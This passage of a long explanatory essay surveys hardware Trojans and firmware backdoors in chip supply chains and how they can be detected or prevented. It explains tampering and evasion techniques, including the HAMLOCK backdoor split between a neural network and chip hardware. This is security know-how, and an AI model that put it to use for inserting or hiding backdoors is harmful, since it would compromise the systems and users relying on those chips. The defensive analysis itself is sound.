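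They tested this in software on an encryption circuit, an Ethernet controller and a circuit that transfers data, using 32 nm and 130 nm libraries. The tampered designs were 1.6 to 6.7 percent larger. Four kinds of machine-learning classifier correctly judged whether a design was infected only 24 to 40 percent of the time. A coin toss would be right about half the time, so the classifiers probably had too little to learn from, and their low scores are weak evidence that the tampering is hard to detect.

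Saravanan and colleagues put the trigger and payload entirely inside altered cells. Their four test designs ranged from 1,990 to 160,756 gates, the basic elements of digital logic. Twenty altered cells increased the size of the smallest design by 3.6 percent and the largest by 0.05 percent. Every detection method they tried missed the Trojans, and several of them check which cells a design contains but not what is inside those cells. However, the researchers first examined each finished design to find suitable cells. A foundry that tampered with its cell library before seeing a customer's design would have to guess which cells would be useful.

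A backdoor can also be divided between a chip and the AI model that runs on it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a few altered neurons in an image-recognition model react strongly to a secret mark in a picture. A Trojan in the chip detects the reaction and changes the model's answer. The model passes inspection because it gives correct answers on clean hardware, and the Trojan can add as little as 0.01 percent to the chip's area and power. The study covers custom chips for small devices, not commercial GPUs.

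None of these experiments involved a leading-edge chip, and the newest process was 28 nm, which foundries introduced around 2011. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that public test designs are much smaller than industrial chips, which can have millions of internal connections. A bigger chip has more places to hide a Trojan, but the attacker also has to search through more of the design for the right target.

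Foundry attackers are also short of time. According to *T-TER*, a foundry with unlimited time could reconstruct the customer's whole design, add a Trojan and lay everything out again, but it could not do this within the deadlines of a normal contract, so it has to make small changes to the design it receives.

However, a foundry can choose its victims to some extent. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that pays for an extra set of masks and alters only part of a batch. A bank that took apart a few of its new smart cards might find nothing wrong and issue altered ones to its customers.

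### After the fab: packaging, firmware and management processors

A packaging plant cannot easily change the silicon, but it could add a second chip to the package or substitute a different chip. Such changes are becoming easier to hide as designers combine several chips in one package. Workers who assemble or repair circuit boards have similar opportunities. *SenTrojan* notes that the factory has usually finished its inspections by then, although an attacker has to fit any extra parts onto a crowded board. Intercepting equipment during delivery, as the NSA has done to Cisco's customers, requires no help from the manufacturer.

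Firmware can be altered without changing the hardware, and some of it has more control over a computer than the operating system does. Computers with Intel processors contain a small second computer, the Converged Security and Management Engine. Intel's *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine* (Hasarfaty, 2019) describes it as a low-power processor with its own firmware, isolated from the software on the main processor. The engine is the main computer's root of trust and helps it start securely. On business models that support it, the engine also lets administrators manage the computer over the network, independently of the operating system.

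AMD's equivalent, the Arm-based Platform Security Processor, starts before the main processor and checks the firmware that follows. Both companies openly disclose these processors and their purpose, but the firmware is mostly closed, and owners cannot replace it with their own.

The Russian security company Positive Technologies has studied Intel's engine for years. In *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, a researcher at the company calls the engine's security architecture highly reliable but describes the engine's access to memory as unrestricted. A backdoor in the engine could therefore read a hospital's patient records while they were in memory, however secure the hospital's operating system was.

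Both engines are documented, and a backdoor is hidden, so neither engine is a backdoor in itself. The worry is that the manufacturer can turn one into a backdoor after the sale. Each chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has digitally signed with a secret key, and it checks the signature with a matching public key. This stops both criminals and owners from installing their own firmware, and it lets whoever controls the secret key decide what the engine does.

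Updates can change the engine a good deal. When researchers found a flaw in the engine's hardware, Intel (2020) responded with workarounds in firmware. A government could add a backdoor the same way if a few firmware engineers and the people who control the key cooperated, and it could send the altered firmware to only one customer. A later update could remove the backdoor.

A backdoor in firmware has weaknesses that one in a chip's circuits doesn't. Firmware updates usually pass through a computer maker such as Dell, and many owners never install them. Anyone who keeps a copy of an update can study it years later, and a valid signature would be strong evidence of who approved it.

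There is no public evidence that Intel or AMD has ever signed such an update. But some customers have wanted most of Intel's engine turned off. In 2017 researchers found an undocumented setting that does this once the computer has started. Intel said it had added the setting for computer makers whose customers were evaluating a US government programme for high-security computers.

### When suppliers work together

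In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper for NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) tried to rank the people who could insert a Trojan in a chip: a designer, an integrator who combines circuits from several sources, and a manufacturer. They scored the threat 10 out of 10 if all three collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. They therefore judged the designer the most dangerous, followed by the integrator and then the manufacturer.

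Rekhi and colleagues reason that designers know the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that will almost never occur by accident, whereas manufacturers have to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector might find it. The scores are not based on measurements and give only a ranking, so an 8 is not meant to be a third worse than a 6.

Their case against the designer is convincing, but they underrate the threat from the manufacturer, who can change dopants or swap cells without adding hardware to the layout. These changes lack a good trigger, but that matters less if the payload is something tests rarely measure, such as slightly poor random numbers.

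Collusion helps attackers in this analysis because each participant can insert a separate Trojan. If inspectors have a 60 percent chance of finding any given Trojan, a single one survives 40 percent of the time, but at least one of three survives 78 percent of the time. This assumes the discoveries are independent, but an inspector who found one Trojan would look much harder for others. Every extra company also makes the secret harder to keep, so a state would probably prefer one well-placed supplier to three.

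Some companies do several of these jobs. TSMC supplies customers with process data and cell libraries, makes masks and wafers, and packages many of its most advanced chips. It could tamper with both the library and the finished chip, as in *LIB-TRAP*, without an outside partner. Intel designs processors, manufactures many of them and signs their firmware, so a government with enough help inside Intel would need little outside help.

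According to Rekhi and colleagues, testing deserves particular protection because a corrupt tester could let altered chips pass no matter who altered them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NIST Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* reports that NIST also plans to apply the method to chips stacked in one package. Those chips often come from different suppliers, so there will be more possible combinations to consider.

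### Whether the factory is the easiest place

The United States could almost certainly insert a backdoor more easily through a chip's design or firmware than at the fab. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all design their chips there, and a few of their engineers could make a change that TSMC would then copy onto every wafer. Firmware would usually be easier still, because the government could wait until it had a target and then alter only that target's machines. Neither method requires a fab, so cheaper fabs would make no difference. American agencies would need a foundry's help mainly to put backdoors in chips that somebody else had designed.

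Taiwan hosts the fabs that make AMD's and Nvidia's processors but has no authority over the people in California who design them or sign their firmware. If its government wanted a backdoor in those processors, the foundry would be its best opportunity, even though TSMC's engineers would have to work from finished layouts. China has its own designers, but its easiest route into foreign equipment is probably through its packaging and circuit board plants that serve foreign companies.

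The concentration of chip production gives an attacker at the foundry only limited help. AMD, Apple and Nvidia each send TSMC a different layout, so TSMC engineers planting backdoors would have to find a target and design a separate change for each layout. A tampered cell library would reach all three companies, but whoever tampered with it would not know in advance how each company would use the cells. Attackers who develop licensed blocks or widely used firmware don't have this difficulty, because the same circuit or code goes into many products and they already understand it.

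Moving fabs to a friendlier country therefore removes only some of the risk. An AMD processor from TSMC's Arizona plant contains the same licensed blocks as one from Taiwan and accepts firmware signed with the same key. A German hospital that distrusts American agencies gains nothing from the move and may be slightly worse off, since the fab, like AMD, is now under American authority.

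## Detecting and preventing tampering by the manufacturer

To check a chip for a backdoor, a buyer can run programs on it, measure it while it works, or look inside it. Premise 4, that none of these checks would reveal one, is roughly true for a hospital with one server but much less true for a company that has the chip's layout file, a good microscope and a few hundred chips to spare.

### Running programs on the chip

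Functional testing means giving a chip inputs and checking its outputs. Chipmakers do this to every chip they sell. It is good at finding manufacturing faults, which aren't designed to escape detection, but a chip with a Trojan that activates only on one particular 64-bit number will almost certainly pass.

Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, tried to improve the odds by having an AI model write the tests. They assumed an attacker would build a trigger from events that rarely happen inside a processor, such as a program asking for data at a misaligned address. To find such events, they simulated the open-source processor mor1kx Cappuccino and noted which signals rarely changed. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote a program to cause each event and revised it if it failed.

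The researchers ran these programs on two other open-source processors, pretending not to know their designs. On Marocchino, which has the same ISA but different circuitry, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83 percent. On PicoRV32, a very small RISC-V processor, they caused 85 percent of the rarest events, but ordinary benchmark programs had already caused nearly all of those.

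The method needs neither the chip's design nor a reference chip (one known to be unaltered), so an ordinary buyer could use it. But Hasan and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, where they could watch every internal signal, and they measured how many possible triggers they set off, not how many Trojans they caught. A buyer with a real chip sees only its outputs. If a Trojan copied an encryption key, the test program would still produce the right answers. A program can also exercise the right circuit but fail to trigger the Trojan because it uses the wrong 64-bit number.

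### Measuring power and timing

Transistors draw current when they switch, so extra circuitry slightly changes a chip's power consumption. It can also slow the signals on any wire it connects to. A tester can measure power consumption and signal delays while the chip performs a fixed task and compare them with those of a reference chip.

However, small differences in manufacturing make even chips from the same wafer vary in speed and power use, and this variation hides the effect of a small Trojan. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), measurements of this kind can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the original design. In a processor with 10 billion transistors, that means at least a million, while a useful Trojan may need only a few hundred.

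Small chips are easier to check. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) tested an Atmel microcontroller, a simple chip of the kind that might control a drone's motors. They recorded its power consumption 2,000 times while it encrypted data with clean firmware, and trained a machine-learning model on most of these recordings to recognise normal behaviour. They then made 2,000 recordings with tampered firmware. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of clean recordings, the model caught 93.2 percent of the tampered ones.

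The detection rate depended heavily on the kind of tampering. When the researchers tested each change separately, the model caught every recording with a Trojan that ran extra calculations, but only 53 percent of those where the firmware flipped one bit of the encrypted output. It caught none of the 1,000 recordings with a hidden command that revealed a secret, because the researchers never used that command during the test.

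That zero is a little suspicious. If those recordings looked like clean ones, the model should have flagged about ten of them by mistake. Instead, it rated practically all of them as more normal than the clean recordings. It may have been responding partly to differences between recording runs, which would also make its successes look better than they should.

Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that all their recordings came from one microcontroller in one session. The recordings therefore include none of the variation between chips, which is the main difficulty in finding a hardware Trojan this way. They propose the method as a quick first screen, with more expensive tests for any chip it flags.

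Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose a shipment of 10,000 chips contains ten altered ones, and the screen performs as well as it did in the laboratory. It would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 100 clean chips, so only one alarm in twelve would be real.

Getting a reference chip is itself difficult. A laboratory can measure a few chips, take them apart to confirm that they match the layout, and use the measurements as its reference. Without that check, a tester can only look for chips that differ from the rest, and will find nothing if the fab has put the same Trojan in all of them.

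### Opening chips under an electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only on an exposed surface, so a laboratory has to destroy the chip to image them. The laboratory then compares the images with the layout file.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works on four real chips from successive process generations. Manufacturing altered chips would have been expensive, so a red team altered the layout files instead. Each chip differed from its file in ten random places, as if a fab had tampered with it. In four of these places the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different cell from the one in the file. Across the four chips, 40 of about 3.4 million cells differed.

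A blue team had to find the changes made to the chips. It milled away each package, etched the silicon off the back and photographed the lowest layer of the circuit. Software then checked for vias where there should have been only filler, and compared each remaining cell with another of the same type. Photographing a chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the software analysis took another two to five.

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells in the 28 nm chip. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a new method that compares the exact positions of the vias in each cell with an average from up to 50 cells of the same type. They found all the replaced cells.

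| Process | Cells in the chip | Added cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
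| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Somebody has to check each false alarm by eye, but 91 among nearly 1.5 million cells is manageable. The newer method did badly on the 65 nm chip because it misclassified bright specks in the images as vias. The older method handled those images well, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

These results are encouraging, but the red team chose its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues tested how often their method would confuse the most similar pairs of cells, it did very badly on the five pairs in the 28 nm library whose vias are in the same places. A sharper microscope would not help much with those pairs. Designers can easily avoid the problem by leaving those cells out, as the previous section described. An attacker could still insert one of them, but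 it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Changes to the dopants are even harder to see. Special techniques can make dopants visible under an electron microscope, but good images of a whole chip would be expensive. The 2015 paper on countermeasures reports that photographing the contact layer, just above the transistors, costs 16 times as much as photographing a layer of metal. According to the paper, finding such Trojans is possible in theory but extremely difficult in a large modern chip.

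Large chips also take a long time to photograph. The blue team took 36 hours to photograph slightly less than a square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, measures about 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the H100's smaller features would require more magnification. A government could buy dozens of microscopes to speed this up, but few other buyers could.

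### Looking through the back of an intact chip

Opening a chip also destroys it, so the buyer has to assume that the other chips are the same as the one the laboratory examined. X-rays can show the transistors of an intact chip, but only with a light source the size of a building, such as the Swiss Light Source near Zurich. Somebody could also tamper with the chip in transit unless the buyer carries it there and back.

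Andrew Huang, known online as bunnie, has developed a much cheaper method. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nm. Ordinary camera sensors can detect some of this light without the filter that normally blocks it. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, shone infrared light through the backs of chips on finished circuit boards and photographed its reflection from the lowest layer of metal, leaving the chips working.

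The main limitation is the wavelength of the light, which blurs anything smaller than about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). A logic gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so it shows up as a blur at best. Memory blocks, sensors and other large structures are easy to recognise. The back of the chip also has to be exposed, as it is in many phone chips and processors but not in chips sealed in plastic.

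*IRIS*, Huang's slides for a talk at a hackers' conference in December 2024, groups tampering by the cost of the equipment needed to detect it.

| Tampering | Huang's example | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|
| False description | A product that isn't what its label claims | Under $1,000 |
| An added block | A network chip that secretly records traffic | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| A small change to the circuit | A processor that skips a memory check after a secret instruction | $10,000 to $100,000 |
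| An edited mask | Encryption hardware that does only part of its work | Over $1 million, or new techniques |

Huang wants infrared imaging to cut these costs by a factor of ten. A manual setup costs less than €300, and an automatic one about €5,000. With reference images, the imaging should easily reveal an added block, such as the few kilobytes of memory that the network chip would need for its recordings. Huang estimates that producing that chip would cost an attacker less than $300,000 up front. The altered processor would need only 10 to 100 extra logic cells. Huang considers such a change "probably detectable", because adding cells usually forces the design software to rearrange others nearby.

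An edited mask would defeat infrared imaging and most other detection methods. The AES-256 cipher scrambles data in 14 rounds, and a chip often has circuitry for one round that it uses repeatedly. In Huang's example, a tiny change to the wiring makes the chip keep the result of only two rounds. It still runs all 14, so its timing and power consumption look about right, and it decrypts its own messages correctly. If the key never leaves the chip, nobody can calculate what the output should have been, so the only sign of tampering is that the encryption is easy to break.

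**Finding hidden memory.** A computer can check its own memory at start-up by erasing it or filling it with a known pattern, so that malicious code can't remain there. But a chip could contain a few extra kilobytes that respond only after a secret sequence of commands, and no software scan would find them. In May 2026, bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Huang's blog, examined how much memory could go undetected in an infrared photograph of the Baochip-1x, a mostly open-source 22 nm chip that Huang helped design.

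The images would show a whole extra memory block, because even the smallest block is far larger than the finest detail they capture. They would also show extra columns, since each group of columns has its own visible circuitry. Individual rows are too small to see, so an extra one could go unnoticed. In one of the chip's typical blocks, which holds 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each, an extra row would store 16 bytes, just enough for a 128-bit encryption key.

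Someone who added that row to the design before it reached the fab would have to use one of the fab's standard memory layouts, and a block with one more row would need a visibly larger address circuit. An attacker inside the fab could instead draw a special memory block by hand. Huang thinks the photograph would probably still reveal the extra row at 22 nm, but can't rule out that someone clever enough could hide it.

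So the photograph reduces the memory that could be hidden from several kilobytes to, at most, a few dozen bytes. The attacker would also need room for the circuitry that hides and uses the row. This is probably the most useful result in the field for ordinary buyers, because they can repeat it at home on the chip they are going to use. But the check works only because the Baochip's published design specifies how much memory the chip should have.

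Huang has also proposed combining infrared imaging with self-tests to detect Trojans that are too small to photograph. Many chips can test their own circuits, but a Trojan could intercept the test and supply the correct answers. Huang's test would mix information from the chip's normal operation into the answer, so a Trojan would need extra memory and logic to fake it. With enough information mixed in, this extra circuitry would be big enough to show up in a photograph. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nm and that smaller processes would need more, but has not yet demonstrated the combination on a chip with a Trojan.

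### Why opening a sample misses targeted tampering

Laboratories can open only a small proportion of chips, so what they find depends on how many the attacker has altered. If a share *f* of a large supply is altered, and a laboratory opens *n* chips at random, the probability that it gets at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A single chip is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* chips are clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

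| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one among 300 | Chips to open for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | nearly 100 percent | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 percent | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 percent | about 300,000 |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it recognises only half of them, matching the 2023 study's detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nm, the chance in the second row falls from 95 to 78 percent. Photographing 300 chips like the 28 nm one would also take one microscope 450 days, at 36 hours per chip. If the chips were Nvidia H200s at $25,000 each, opening them would destroy $7.5 million worth of hardware.

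Inspection is a much better defence against mass tampering than against targeted tampering. A government that altered every Intel processor would risk exposure each time anyone inspected one. If it altered only a hundred processors on their way to one ministry, inspections elsewhere would never find them.

The ministry's own inspections might detect the tampering, because *f* is the share of altered chips among those the laboratory samples from. Suppose the ministry buys 20 servers with one processor each. If all 20 processors are altered, opening one is enough to find the tampering. If only one is altered, opening five gives a 25 percent chance of finding it and leaves 15 usable processors. An attacker who expects inspections will therefore alter as few chips as possible. Infrared imaging is far more useful because the ministry could photograph all 20 processors and still use them, though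 it would miss the smallest changes.

Buyers could also share the work. If 100 companies each opened three chips from a product line with 1 percent altered, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of them got an altered chip. But the others benefit only if that company tells them. Huang claims in his slides that public companies that check their chips keep quiet about problems, because disclosure is bad for business, and that the general public checks hardly anything. If that is right, attackers currently run little risk even if they tamper with chips on a large scale.

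### Split manufacturing and logic locking

Designers can also try to prevent the fab from tampering. Most prevention methods withhold information about the circuit, since someone who doesn't understand it will struggle to add a useful backdoor.

In split manufacturing, one fab makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the upper layers. Only the first has to be a leading-edge fab, because the upper wires are much thicker and can be made by an older, cheaper fab that the designer trusts. The leading-edge fab never sees how the whole circuit connects. This would partly get around premise 1, because a government could have a trusted fab of its own without paying for the newest machines.

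The two fabs have to agree on dimensions and materials, transport half-finished wafers without contaminating them, and align the second fab's wires precisely with the first's work. If too many chips fail, each fab can blame the other. A foundry with plenty of customers has little reason to accept such an arrangement, and the Pentagon, with less than 1 percent of the chip market, can't easily insist on it.

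An attacker can also guess many of the missing wires, because design software puts connected cells close together to keep the wires short. The attacker can start by assuming that each loose end joins the nearest suitable one. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this and similar clues to correctly reconnect 96 percent of the missing wires in a set of test circuits. Designers can move cells around to mislead an attacker, but this makes the wires longer and the chip slower. Split manufacturing also doesn't stop an attacker from weakening a circuit that is recognisable from its lower layers, such as a random number generator.

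In **logic locking**, the designer adds extra gates to the circuit, each controlled by one bit of a secret key. A gate with the right bit lets the signal through unchanged, and one with the wrong bit inverts it. The chips give wrong answers until the designer loads the key, after they come back from the fab. The extra gates take up space, use power and slow the chip down, and the key needs protected storage.

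In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed how to find a chip's key far faster than by trying every possibility, which would be hopeless for a 64-bit key. The attacker needs the locked layout, which a foundry has, and a working chip bought in a shop. The attacker uses software to find an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs, then tries that input on the working chip. The result rules out at least one of the two keys and usually many others. Repeating this enough times yields a working key. The three researchers unlocked most of the circuits they tried. Researchers have since designed locks that resist this attack, but others have found ways around many of them.

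An attacker who knows the key may not need to tamper with the lock, and Huang notes that a few extra gates are enough to bypass a simple one. *ZTEE*, an article from Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, adds that logic locking mainly protects the designer from foundries that might copy the chip or depart from its design. Locking gives the user no assurance about the designer, who holds the key.

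**Protecting the layout.** Other defences make it harder to add a Trojan to the chip's layout. *T-TER* surrounds the most sensitive wires with guard wires, so an attacker can't connect a Trojan to them without disturbing the guard wires. Designers can also fill empty spots where an attacker might add circuitry. When four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to secure layouts for a 7 nm process against three experienced attackers, even their best layouts had weaknesses. Designers can instead build Trojan detectors into the chip, but the fab makes those too and could alter them so they never raise an alarm.

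Some of the most useful precautions are administrative. One person with access to the layout file can change a few cells, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers and foundries first control who can open the file, log every change, and check that the file received is the one the designer sent. These measures cost little and would stop an outside intruder or a lone employee, but not a foundry whose management was cooperating with its government.

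### Why inspection needs an honest design

Puschner's and Dorschel's teams both had to assume that the original layout was clean, because a microscope can only show whether a chip matches its layout file. If AMD's engineers put a backdoor in a processor, TSMC would manufacture it and the inspectors would report a match. The same applies to a backdoor in a licensed block from Arm, or to one that design software added before the layout was finished. Huang likewise sets aside chips that are "bad by design" and asks only whether someone has modified the chip since.

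Few people have the layout file anyway. Leading-edge foundries treat their process details as trade secrets, and Flashbots explains that the foundries' confidentiality agreements prevent designers from publishing layouts that would reveal them. AMD can compare its processors with the file it sent to TSMC, but a German hospital can't. The hospital could ask AMD for its inspection results, but it would then have to trust AMD to inspect the chips accurately and report the results honestly.

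Even with the file, the hospital would see billions of shapes without knowing what they are for. It would also need the original description of the circuit, a way to confirm that the layout matches it, and engineers who understand both. It would have to check the firmware separately, because photographs of the circuit don't show what code the chip will accept later.

Premise 4 is therefore close to true for ordinary users, who face both dishonest designers and dishonest fabs. It is much weaker for a designer checking a foundry, at least in the process generations that researchers have tested. If Taiwan's government had TSMC add circuitry to every AMD processor, AMD would have a reasonable chance of finding it and a strong incentive to look. But if the American government had AMD add the circuitry, nobody outside AMD would have a clean design file to compare the chips with.

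### What nobody has shown for leading-edge chips

The electron microscope studies stopped at 28 nm and Huang's memory measurements at 22 nm, both several generations behind the chips in new phones and data centres. Dorschel and colleagues expect inspection to become harder with each generation, because cells have to be more regular to fit closer together. Their evidence is mainly one 28 nm library, so this is more a plausible guess than an established trend. It is consistent with the results of the blue team, whose only misses were at 28 nm.

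Infrared imaging will show less detail as circuits shrink. In the newest processes, dozens of logic cells would fit inside a single pixel of Huang's sharpest photographs. Large memory blocks would still be visible, and Huang expects to be able to measure their size to within a few rows or columns even below 10 nm. But an attacker could hide more circuitry in the blur with each generation of chips.

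The newest chips may also block infrared imaging from the back altogether. This imaging works because there is normally only silicon there, but Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16 processes move the wires that supply power to the back of the chip. Infrared light does not pass through metal, so an inspector would have to remove those wires first, and the chip would no longer work.

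## Open instruction sets, designs and manufacturing data as a check

A buyer who photographs the inside of a processor usually has nothing to compare the picture with, because the designer and the foundry keep the layout secret. Some engineers therefore want chipmakers to publish their work, as many programmers publish their source code. A company can publish a chip's instruction set, its circuit design or the data needed to manufacture it. How much this helps depends on who tampers with the chip.

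### What outsiders can check

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing RISC-V, an open instruction set, in 2010. Minnich (2020), in *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*, points out that RISC-V defines how a processor must work and is not itself a processor. Nvidia, for instance, puts between ten and forty small RISC-V processors of its own design in each of its graphics chips and keeps their circuits secret. Such a processor could pass every test of the published instructions and still respond to a secret one, so an open instruction set does not by itself expose tampering.

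An open instruction set does let more people design processors. Arm did not allow its cheapest cores to include a memory management unit, the circuit that keeps each program out of the others' memory, in order to protect sales of its expensive cores. Huang recounts this in *Baochip-1x*, a 2026 post about the mostly open chip of that name. RISC-V let Huang add the circuit without anyone's permission. But designers still mostly rely on closed software to lay out their chips, and ChinaTalk's *Labs Over Fabs* estimated around 2021 that open replacements for the leading tools could be decades away.

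An open circuit design lets outsiders check much more. The best-known example is OpenTitan, a root-of-trust chip. Google and its partners spent seven years developing it, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains it. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first version. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), it began shipping in Chromebook laptops in March 2026 and was due in Google's data centres later in the year. More than 275 people have contributed to the design. If one of Google's engineers added a backdoor to the published circuit, any of these contributors, or anyone else who examined the design, could find it.

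Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is an open root-of-trust block that goes inside larger data-centre chips. It reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Ships in Chromebooks*. A buyer of a server processor with a Caliptra block can read the design of the part that checks the firmware, but not that of the rest of the processor.

Outsiders do find weaknesses by studying a chip's design. When Huang published the post about the Baochip-1x, a reader who had studied its circuits commented that one encryption block seemed to rely on a protection that researchers had shown in 2005 to leak information. Huang had not designed that block and thought the reader could well be right. It was presumably an honest mistake, but a deliberate weakness could look the same.

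Laboratories can also repeat each other's tests. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked OpenTitan with lasers and measured its power consumption and other emissions to see whether its keys leaked. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, so it was not a complete outsider, but anyone can download the test programs and try to reproduce the results. The tests show how well the chip withstands a thief who has stolen the laptop, but the institute was not looking for changes made by the factory.

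An open circuit design can't reveal such changes. OpenTitan's processor core is Ibex, the core in which Dorschel and colleagues disabled the permission check by swapping two or three cells. The published design would look the same after the swap.

An inspector looking for tampering needs the finished layout, which is usually secret. In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American foundry, published the process design kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process. A designer who uses that kit can publish the complete layout. Outsiders can then check that it matches the circuit description, which would expose tampering by a layout contractor, by design software or by the supplier of the standard cells. SkyWater could still alter the masks, and detecting that would require examining the finished chips.

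| What is open | Example | Tampering that outsiders could find | Tampering they would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V | None | All of it |
| Circuit design | OpenTitan, Caliptra | Backdoors in the published circuit | Changes by design software, layout contractors, the fab, packaging plants or couriers |
| Circuit design, process design kit and finished layout | A chip made with SkyWater's 130 nm kit | The above, plus changes made before the layout reached the fab | Changes by the fab, packaging plants or couriers, unless someone inspects the chip |

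The table leaves out firmware, which needs its own check. Developers can publish their firmware even if the hardware is closed, and owners can then compare the published code with what their machines run.

SkyWater's old 130 nm process makes inspection easier. The standard cells most designers use with the kit are about 2.7 micrometres tall, over three times the height of a gate in a 28 nm process, so Huang's infrared camera should be able to distinguish individual cells. But a circuit needs about 35 times as much silicon at 130 nm as at 22 nm, if area scales with the square of the number in the process name. Huang once imagined a fully open security chip at $200 beside a mostly open one at $5, and expected nearly everyone to buy the cheaper one.

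Other foundries have since published kits, including GlobalFoundries for a 180 nm process and IHP, a German research institute, for a 130 nm one. A German hospital could therefore have a small, fully open chip made in Germany. No foundry has published a kit for a process near the leading edge, and Huang estimates that open tools and processes could take more than a decade to produce chips that compete on price.

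### Why a published design is not enough

Huang has spent years making open hardware, yet *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, Huang's essay describing the building of the Novena laptop, concludes that "open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware". The argument starts from the reason people trust open software.

The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code, and almost none of its users have read any of them. They rely on experts who have, and use a hash to confirm that they are running what the experts reviewed. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded copy and compares it with the published hash. If they match, the copy is identical to the published file, regardless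 of who handled it along the way. The check takes seconds, and the computer can repeat it just before running the program.

Nobody can check a chip by calculating its hash, as they can with software. If AMD published every mask for a processor, a hospital still could not confirm that its own processor matched them without destroying it. Even if the factory were honest, somebody could swap the chip afterwards. Huang notes that a criminal could buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the shop for the next customer.

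Even the software check depends on the hardware, since a tampered processor could report the correct hash for a malicious program.

Huang's reasoning is convincing about tampering in the fab or during delivery, but "precisely as trustworthy" overstates the case. The American government would need only a few of AMD's engineers to add a backdoor to a closed processor. If the processor were open, those engineers would have to hide the backdoor in a design anyone can read, or get the foundry or a courier to add it later. That is harder for a government whose main advantage is its authority over the designer. Taiwan's government gains little from secrecy at AMD, and an open design might even help it, because TSMC's engineers would no longer have to work out what each part of the layout does.

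A published design also makes new tests possible, as Huang has recognised elsewhere. An owner could feed the same random inputs to the chip and to a simulation of its circuit, then look for differences. Another test is to raise the clock speed until part of the chip fails. The owner can predict from the design which path should fail first, and a Trojan attached to another path might slow that path enough to make it fail first instead. The owner of a closed chip cannot carry out either test properly, although a dormant Trojan could escape both even when the design is published.

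Minnich, a software engineer at Google, wrote the 2020 paper for a workshop on CATALINK, a proposed system for leaders of nuclear-armed states to talk to each other in a crisis. Governments that suspect each other of tampering would have to trust it. Minnich argues that the whole system has to be open source, down to the transistors, because the usual approach to closed firmware is to "trust, but don't verify". In the 1980s anyone could write the firmware for a PC, but a single small chip on a recent circuit board can be more complex than that whole PC, and outsiders can't read its code.

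Minnich wants to start again with RISC-V processors and new software in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common programming errors. This would remove the closed code that Huang complained about in Novena, which runs before the owner's first instruction. But a government still couldn't tell whether the processor in its own CATALINK terminal matched the published design unless somebody built hardware that its owner could check.

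### Devices that owners can inspect

Huang recommends making hardware much simpler, so that owners can inspect an entire device themselves and not only its processor. They should then be able to seal the device with their own keys, so that they don't have to inspect it again every time they've left it in a hotel room.

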